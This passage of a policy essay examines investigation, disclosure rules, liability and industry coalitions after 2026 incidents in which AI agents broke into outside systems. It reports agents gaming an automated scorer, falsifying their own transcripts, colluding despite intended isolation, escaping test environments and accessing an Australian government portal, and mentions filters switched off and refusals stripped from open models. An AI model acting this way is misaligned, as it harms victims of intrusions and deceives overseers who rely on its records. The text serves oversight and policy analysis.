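None of these is a complete answer. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal measurements, so a developer may have good grounds for refusing a particular request, and someone has to settle such disagreements. But Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would.

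*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows a further precaution from company mergers. Buyers often have a company's confidential records examined in a "clean room", an isolated digital environment, by a "clean team" that takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Even a company's own auditors face the same trade-off between security and access. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), weights, logs and infrastructure details carry the highest security risk, but auditors who don't see them can't vouch for the model itself.

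Keeping a model secret while investigating an incident may be easier than it looks, because investigators often need the logs more than the weights, and nobody can run the model from a leaked log. Logs may still contain passwords, customer data or clues about how the developer trained the model, so the developer will probably want some control over them.

### Three reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders this kind of access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

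OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions in advance. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers say that, apart from cuts they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

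The reviewers found that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test's automated scorer worked than for test answers, because many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. This changed the public account, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had both concluded that the agents were looking for the answers. The reviewers also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

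The reviewers might have missed much of this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts (records of one agent's actions and reasoning) and later about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the senders of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

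OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or certain author for six more. They estimated the coverage at a little over 90%. They learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified entries in some of their own transcripts. They found this in about 7% of transcripts, and every case they noticed was a small experiment.

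Tracing a random sample from one set of records to another is worth copying because it lets outsiders who rely on a company's records estimate how much the company has left out, whether on purpose or by accident. They can't tell this just by reading the records.

### What the reviewers couldn't examine

The agreement excluded from the review OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security damage. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and how the behaviour had arisen. One OpenAI researcher told the reviewers that training agents to work together might explain why the agents had cooperated in the attack, but the reviewers couldn't pursue this.

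The METR and Redwood review is good evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about how the company behaved. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own report, and CrowdStrike's paid check of it, to judge the decisions staff made before the attack. The METR and Redwood reviewers didn't see that report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it.

Their access was also unusual by the standards of the 2024 paper. They saw over a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, but they couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. If the model had been open-weight, they could have rerun it, but nobody could have guaranteed them the transcripts.

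Most transcripts were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its cybersecurity filters got in the way until OpenAI switched them off, a step the reviewers call crucial to their work. Hugging Face had run into the same kind of obstacle with the Claude models, but it was not working alongside their provider.

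GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it described. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The reviewers saw no sign that the model was lying but couldn't rule that out. Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model, open or closed, would have been a useful safeguard, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that objection.

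The reviewers say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A company that can choose whether to invite reviewers has influence over them even if it never asks for changes.

### How long it took to tell anyone

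Nobody can call in investigators until they know an incident has happened. Three developers of closed models took months to disclose that their agents had entered other organisations' systems in 2026.

| Developer | Affected organisations | First access | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Told the government on 10 September | 84 days |
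| Anthropic | Three organisations | April | Made public on 30 July | Three to four months |
| Google | Three companies | May | Confirmed in September | Three to five months |

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions Anthropic's three cases, and a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, dates Google's to May. The delays aren't strictly comparable, because the Australian one is measured to when OpenAI told the victim and the other two to a public statement. Anthropic or Google may have told the affected organisations sooner.

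The Australian portal held statistics on healthcare use, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent did reach non-public files and write files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

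Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on news reports and OpenAI's statement, says the company found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older tests. By then, about eight weeks of the 84 days had passed without anyone noticing, and nearly four more passed before Australia knew. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

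The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September, and the agency that runs the portal informed Australia's cybersecurity authority on 15 September. The government first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. A known contact for urgent reports would have helped, whatever the law required of OpenAI.

Australia's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion. The government learned of it only because closed access let OpenAI keep records and search them, and even then the warning came late. If the agent had run on a downloaded model, the intrusion might never have been discovered.

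### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from these two duties if it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence, along with the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence may not qualify for the exemption.

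The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not the weights are public.

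The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including two days for disrupted infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

A rough calculation shows how an open model could stay below the threshold. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. A model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs

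$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{24}$$

calculations, a little under the European limit. Like GLM-5.2, such a model could have hundreds of billions of parameters in total. Later training adds to the count and could push it over the line. These numbers are invented, but they show that a threshold based on computing power may miss a capable model that its developer trained efficiently.

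The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company could argue that the reporting duty didn't apply to them. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million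 also have to publish a safety framework, and they send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

The law makes no exception for open weights. But its penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that publishes a very powerful model must report incidents but doesn't face those penalties if it fails to.

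At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said that the July attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under these rules, according to Mission Local. A critical safety incident generally involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which Fortune (2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. The falsified transcripts come closest to this, but METR and Redwood published that finding after the hearing, and the agents appear to have been trying to fool an automated scorer.

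The law would have helped only a little even if it had covered the Australian case. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a report would have been due around the end of August, 73 days after the intrusion instead of 84. The report would have gone to California, not Australia. State officials may pass reports to the federal government and other agencies, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office publishes summaries without trade secrets or information that could compromise security.

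The reporting duty fits open-weight models even less well. A developer can't discover an incident on a machine it has no access to, so the reporting period may never start. O'Melveny, a law firm, points out that members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. A hospital that traced an attack to a downloaded model could do so if the harm was serious enough and the hospital could identify the model.

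*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. Shorter deadlines help only with incidents that the developer has noticed and that legally count as serious.

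### Whether anyone checks the reports

SB 53 leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety measures, on the principle that they know the technology best. Singer and colleagues support this as a first step, but want California to build up independent testing and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is more critical. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

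In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Outsiders could compare the framework with the published safety report, but they didn't have the internal access needed to check which safeguards OpenAI had used.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed it. An annual audit might not have caught the July attack, but an auditor with a right to see OpenAI's records could have examined the decisions that METR and Redwood had to leave out.

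In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It now wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close the most obvious gap, since the July agents were taking a test. It would help victims more if developers also had to warn them directly, within days of finding evidence and before finishing an investigation.

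### Who pays for harm from a test

Reporting an incident does not compensate its victims. SB 53 gives them no right to sue a developer for violating the act, so they have to seek compensation under general law. The dispute between Hugging Face and OpenAI did not test that law. According to Help Net Security, they settled it when Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which left open who would bear the cost of a future incident.

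The victim would most likely sue for negligence, and would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. If the developer was testing a closed model, the victim knows whom to sue once the developer has been identified, and that developer chose the model, the test and the safeguards. OpenAI's report describes warnings its staff received before the attack, which a court might consider evidence of carelessness.

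A company that publishes a candid account of an incident also helps the people who might sue it, which gives it an incentive to stay silent. Legislators could reduce that incentive by requiring prompt disclosure or by lowering penalties for companies that come forward.

Criminal law is another possibility. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. But these offences usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter the Medicare portal. Prosecutors might have a stronger case against a company that kept running similar tests after learning that its agents had broken into other systems.

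The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give European victims another legal option. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This gives claimants some of the access that auditors currently have to negotiate. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use the directive.

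### Who pays when someone has altered an open model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, someone else removes its refusals, a website hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems.

| Party | Reason to hold them liable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Carried out the attack | Often unidentified or abroad |
| Person who altered the model | Made the harmful version and may have advertised it for attacks | May be anonymous, and the copy may have lawful uses |
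| Website | Distributed the copy, perhaps after a warning | May not know what people do with it, and US law protects sites from many claims over users' content |
| Original developer | Could foresee that someone would remove the refusals | Two other people's deliberate acts came in between |

The developer and the website may be the only two of the four that the hospital can both find and collect money from. Suing the developer would still be difficult, because the hospital would have to prove which model the criminal used and that a closed or weaker model wouldn't have worked just as well. The second point is the same question of marginal risk, but here a court would decide it.

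Someone who removes the refusals from an open model generally doesn't take on a developer's duties under the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, those duties generally apply only if a modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The EU's product liability rules are somewhat stricter, since a business that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but perhaps not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers.

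Making developers pay for any harm people cause with altered copies would probably end most open releases, because no developer could monitor the copies or estimate the cost. A narrower rule would base liability on whether the developer tested the model with its refusals removed before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and whether it acted reasonably on the results. The developer controls both decisions, and investigators could check them using records made before the release.

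## How industry coalitions define safe AI infrastructure

The reporting laws cover only serious incidents, so most of the everyday rules for running AI agents come from the companies that build and use them. Several industry groups are trying to write shared rules, but they disagree about what makes AI infrastructure safe. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, wants defenders to have tools they can inspect, change and run on their own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI rely more on trusted access, which gives their strongest models to vetted defenders before other people can use them.

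### Safety as a property of the whole agent

According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance's launch statement of 27 July, safety depends on identity, permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation, as well as on whether a model's weights are open. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, divides an agent into seven layers. The last column of the table below applies them to a hypothetical agent that helps investigate a break-in.

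| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and inference | Reasons and generates text | Suggests which log to search next |
| Agent and context | Plans, remembers, chooses tools | Keeps a list of accounts the intruder used |
| Guest harness | Coordinates the work and requests actions | Asks to open a log file |
| Policy, identity and governance | Applies rules, budgets and approvals | Lets the agent read logs but not change them |
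| Enforcement | Allows, narrows or blocks an action at the affected system | The log server refuses to delete entries |
| Containment and recovery | Isolates or stops the agent and undoes changes | Cuts the agent off and restores damaged files |
| Trusted foundation | Provides hardware identity, isolation, protected keys and evidence | Keeps a record that the agent can't alter |

This definition fits the July attack well. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and its staff had let the test continue after a warning. Neither failure involved published weights. An organisation that runs its own agents can use the lower layers to block an action even when the model makes a bad decision.

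A criminal who runs an agent controls nearly all of these layers and can leave out the restrictive ones. The victim then has only the controls on its own systems, such as the log server that blocks the deletion of entries.

### What the main contributions do

HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give each piece of software an identity that other software can verify. SPIFFE is the standard and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When an AI agent starts, SPIRE checks which machine and software it is running on, then issues a short-lived certificate. Other services check this certificate before accepting the agent's requests. An intruder who copies a certificate can use it only briefly, whereas a stolen password may work for months. But a certificate only identifies the program making a request. If an authorised agent starts doing something harmful, its certificate is still valid and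 another control has to stop it.

Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for model weights. Some older formats can hold code that runs when someone loads the model, so a malicious uploader could take over that person's computer. A Safetensors file contains only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. This protects the person who loads the model, but it doesn't make an uncensored model less likely to help an attacker.

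Nvidia's main contribution at the launch was NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent), a research framework for harnesses that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. A trace helps investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but it doesn't stop the agent, so NOOA can't be relied on to contain a hostile one. Other tools do more to contain agents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published on 4 August, describes OpenShell, a program that restricts what an agent can see and do. Amazon contributes Cedar, a language organisations can use to specify exactly which actions an agent may take. Under the same Cedar rules, the same request always gets the same answer, which isn't true of a model's trained refusals.

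Uber has published parts of a system called ADR, which links an agent's prompt to its reasoning, tool use and outcome. ADR covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. It first checks sessions using little computation, then analyzes the most likely threats more closely. Perplexity's Numbat keeps a similar record on desktop computers. Because these tools monitor agents on a company's own machines, they would probably have helped OpenAI in July more than Hugging Face, which needed records of someone else's agents.

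Other tools help with recovery. LangChain is changing its harnesses so that an agent can resume from a saved state, or switch to another model when the main one fails. Switching could be very useful to a security team if it also worked when a model refuses a request. Veeam's Kanister restores data to a known-good state, which fits the Cloud Security Alliance's advice to rebuild suspect systems.

### Misuse of the model itself

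Fewer of the contributions deal with how a model behaves. Nvidia's Garak scans a model for data leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Microsoft's PyRIT automates similar attacks, and its RAMPART turns testers' findings into tests that rerun whenever the software changes. Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that classifies content for safety.

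These tools help an organisation that wants its model to behave well. They don't restrain someone who has downloaded the weights for an attack, who can skip the scan and leave out the filter. Cognition, another member, has released an evaluation of models derived from open ones. Nvidia says the evaluation shows that further training can reduce their security risks, though further training by someone else may undo the improvement.

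Some contributions could also help attackers. Capital One's VulnHunter and harnesses from Cloudflare and Visa look for flaws in code. Microsoft's MDASH coordinates several agents that find bugs, debate whether they are real and prove that someone could exploit them. A company can run such a tool on its own code, but an attacker could run it on any open-source program the company depends on. Whether publishing these tools helps defence depends on how quickly repairs reach users.

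The alliance asks policymakers to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", but the case isn't equally strong for all three. An identity system or a permissions language works just as well with a closed model, and publishing one gives attackers very little, whereas publishing the weights of a model that can carry out attacks may help them a great deal. The alliance's contributions are therefore better evidence for open tooling than for open weights. The alliance does cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, but it claims the model helped contain the intrusion, which the published timelines don't support.

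The statement acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. It says that closed models also carry risks, and it recommends combining openness with safeguards, rules against misuse, testing and rapid repair. Rapid repair can fix tools, but it cannot change a copy of a model that an attacker already has.

Not every member takes such a strong line on open models. When the software company GitLab joined in October, it wrote in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it didn't want "to position open weight and closed models as opposites". It wants customers to be able to choose either. The alliance's own statement also says that defenders need both.

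### The proposal to share incidents and near misses

On 4 August, the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice and tests that anyone could reuse. It would apply to both open and closed models.

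According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system

- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this isn't authorised.

Members would also report certain near misses, whether or not anyone intended them. An operator that thought its agent was working in a simulation would still have to report the incident. This rule would cover the July attack and most of the other escapes from tests in 2026.

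Members would preserve the prompts and the agent's traces, tool use, permissions and credentials. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) adds that the evidence could include the exact versions of the model and its safeguards, human approvals and a complete timeline. The versions matter because a provider may have changed a hosted model before investigators try to reproduce its behavior. Reviewers would also check whether an outside partner, such as a cloud or testing company, had undermined a control the operator relied on.

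The draft sets these deadlines. The one for customers comes from Cybersecurity Dive and the rest from Axios.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report where appropriate |
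| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The public would see less than SAFE does, and a member could omit details from its published report for legal or security reasons. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

The draft lists several possible recommendations for cases where agents reach real systems by mistake. Operators would block outgoing network connections they had not approved, keep a list of permitted targets, have someone independent check the isolation, and watch the agents' actions as they happen. The agent would stop automatically whenever it was unclear what it was allowed to do. At OpenAI in June, an automatic stop would have required someone to justify restarting the test.

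### What near misses could reveal

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, expects near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he points out that nobody publishes accounts of agents that test a boundary and fail. The usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't fit this behaviour, because there may be no patch to issue.

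To see what companies could learn by pooling these cases, suppose ten companies use the same faulty test environment for 5,000 runs each. On average, an agent probes the boundary once in 1,000 runs and breaks out once in 100,000.

| | One company | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of probes | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that no agent has broken out | 95% | 61% |

A company that sees five odd probes could easily dismiss them as noise, but if ten companies sent the same description to an exchange, the exchange would have good reason to suspect the environment, quite possibly before any agent had escaped.

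The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants formal reporting rules to define reportable events narrowly, using evidence about harm. It considers voluntary channels better for near misses and less serious events. This differs less from SAFE than it seems to, because joining SAFE would itself be voluntary. The forum is right that a legal duty to report every anomaly could overwhelm a regulator with false alarms.

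The definitions could still lead to different decisions. In the Australian Medicare portal case, OpenAI's agent reached non-public files, but nobody found evidence that it had seen patient records. The SAFE draft counts unauthorised access as enough for a report, while a definition based on harm might exclude this case. I think access is the better test for learning from failures, because how much harm follows is partly luck.

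### Who would report to SAFE

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose agents all entered other organisations' systems in 2026, weren't members of the alliance on 9 October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). SAFE could have made a difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told Australia on 10 September. The draft would have required OpenAI to warn Australia as soon as possible and, if the four business days run from discovery, to report to SAFE in August. But the rule is voluntary and doesn't bind companies that haven't joined. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much support the guidelines would get without OpenAI and Anthropic.

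SAFE is also much better suited to accidents than to crime. A company whose agent has escaped may report it, but a criminal who runs an uncensored model won't. The victim could describe the attack, but usually without the prompts and traces that SAFE is meant to collect.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the programme follows NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, with the harness as the flight recorder. In aviation, NASA receives confidential accounts from pilots and other staff, while separate government accident investigators read the flight recorders and have legal power to obtain them. SAFE would depend on its members for both the accounts and the recordings.

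SAFE has no formal protection for companies that disclose damaging details, so a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as it can. By contrast, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" so far, but he may have been hearing from the companies most willing to share.

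SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the alliance was inviting comments on it through its website. No one has to meet the deadlines until members adopt final rules.

### Safety through trusted access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak treat the model's capability as the main danger. They give vetted defenders time to fix their software before others have the same capability, and the provider can revoke access for anyone who abuses it. These restrictions address misuse of the model directly, unlike most of the alliance's tools.

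The provider also decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to only a small number of Glasswing partners. Hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used programs may need help just as much, but they have less to offer a provider and may find it harder to prove they can handle access safely.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the emergency, a day after the two companies had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI can evidently move fast, but it had an unusual reason to do so because its own agents had caused the damage. A provider would not have that reason to help a company attacked by an unrelated party.

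Faster approval during an incident would be risky. The provider must confirm that the applicant is the victim, but an intruder may be reading the victim's email or using its accounts, and could apply for access in its name. It would be safer for a provider to check organisations in advance, record whom to telephone, and switch on the extra access only when an organisation needs it. Such a register could include many small organisations without giving them all permanent access to a powerful model.

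Approved users can also lose access, as Glasswing partners did with Mythos 5 after the government's order in June. This supports the alliance's warning about single points of failure. A security team with trusted access still needs a second model that neither the provider nor the government can switch off during an investigation.

### Where the rivals already cooperate

The Coalition for Secure AI predates this argument. Both camps helped found it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as its leading sponsors, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and others in a second group. A governing board manages the technical programme with help from a technical steering committee.

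This coalition covers the secure building, deployment and operation of AI systems. Its list of risks includes

- model theft;
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data;
- prompt injection;
- large-scale abuse;
- inference attacks, which extract private information from a model's answers.

Model theft mainly concerns developers that keep their weights secret. A company that publishes its weights may still want to protect an unreleased version, but it can't rely on secrecy as a lasting safeguard. The coalition's definition therefore allows for closed models, which the alliance's emphasis on inspection doesn't. The coalition's practical work is less divisive. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the coalition was starting three open-source projects, one of which would catalogue common weaknesses in machine-learning software, suggest remedies and produce a security scorecard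 for developers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also work with Nvidia in Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to repair important open-source software. Akrites has a shared incident response team and one standard process for reporting flaws confidentially before making them public. The alliance says it builds on Akrites. The three companies' absence from the alliance therefore doesn't mean that they reject joint security work, since they are willing to share engineers and money with Nvidia to secure open-source code.

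### Missing laboratories and vetted members

According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Amodei said Anthropic stayed out of the alliance because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. That objection applies to the alliance's position on weights, but not to its work on identity, logs or incident reports. Anthropic could take part in SAFE without publishing a model if the alliance separated the exchange from its campaign for open weights.

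OpenAI's absence is harder to explain because it signed the July letter. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told journalists who asked about it in October that the Linux Foundation still had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to vet. Tech.eu doesn't report him saying whether OpenAI was one of them. He defended the vetting by saying that some companies, countries or organisations might be undesirable members. So the alliance screens applicants too, although anyone can use the tools it publishes without joining.

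Its membership grew very quickly at first:

| Date in 2026 | Published membership |
|---|---|
| 27 July | 37 organisations |
| 4 August | More than 120 |
| 25 October | 122 on Nvidia's page |

Nvidia kept adding names to its July announcement, where it calls all 122 "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which joined on 4 August. GitLab announced its membership on 19 October but wasn't yet on the list six days later. The number of names doesn't show how much anyone contributes. When asked whether rivals would share information, Weatherford pointed to the large membership but admitted that companies would consider whether sharing benefited them.

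### Who governs the alliance

Nvidia launched the alliance without publishing a charter or announcing an independent board or a funding model, so critics could reasonably ask whether the other companies would be members in name only. Nvidia responded on 2 September by moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation, whose role is to give competing companies a neutral place to work together.

The move reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The foundation was a founding partner and promotes open models, so it is neutral between vendors but not on open weights. Nvidia could also keep much of its influence if it supplied most of the money, staff or code. Voting rules and published accounts would make that influence easier to judge.

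Nvidia sells the chips that private models need, and it also has an interest in how AI is regulated. Weatherford told the October audience that the company was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about new AI laws.

The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face. Hugging Face supplied the alliance's main example, contributed Safetensors and helped draft SAFE. The purchase would put two of the five companies named as drafters under the same owner. Nvidia would also own the site where people download thousands of uncensored models, and would have to decide which to remove. The SAFE draft proposes that no single vendor control its findings, a rule that has become more important since August.

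These interests matter less for the tools than for SAFE. Outsiders can read the published code and test whether it works, whoever paid for it. They couldn't check confidential incident reports, so they would have to trust the people who decided which failures to publish.

### The definitions side by side

| Programme | What it counts as safe | Who takes part | Binding duties | How outsiders can check |
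|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Tools that defenders can inspect, adapt and run across the whole agent | 122 organisations on Nvidia's list of 25 October 2026 | No common safety duties in its launch statement | Read and test the published code |
| SAFE | Sharing incidents and near misses, then fixing failures that recur | Proposed for developers, users, cloud companies, researchers and others | None while it is a draft; deadlines for members if adopted | Preliminary public reports and reusable tests, if adopted |
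| Project Glasswing | Strong models for selected defenders first | A small number of partners chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic's conditions of access | Mostly through what Anthropic and its partners publish |
| Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | Stronger or less restricted models for vetted defenders first | Users approved by OpenAI, including Hugging Face since July 2026 | OpenAI's conditions of access | Mostly through what OpenAI and its users publish |
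| Coalition for Secure AI | Protection against theft, tampering and abuse throughout a system's life | 14 founding sponsors in July 2024, including Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary guidance | Read and test its open-source work |
| Frontier Model Forum | Formal reports for clearly defined harms, voluntary sharing for near misses | Developers of advanced models | None from its 2026 proposals on reporting | Read its publications |
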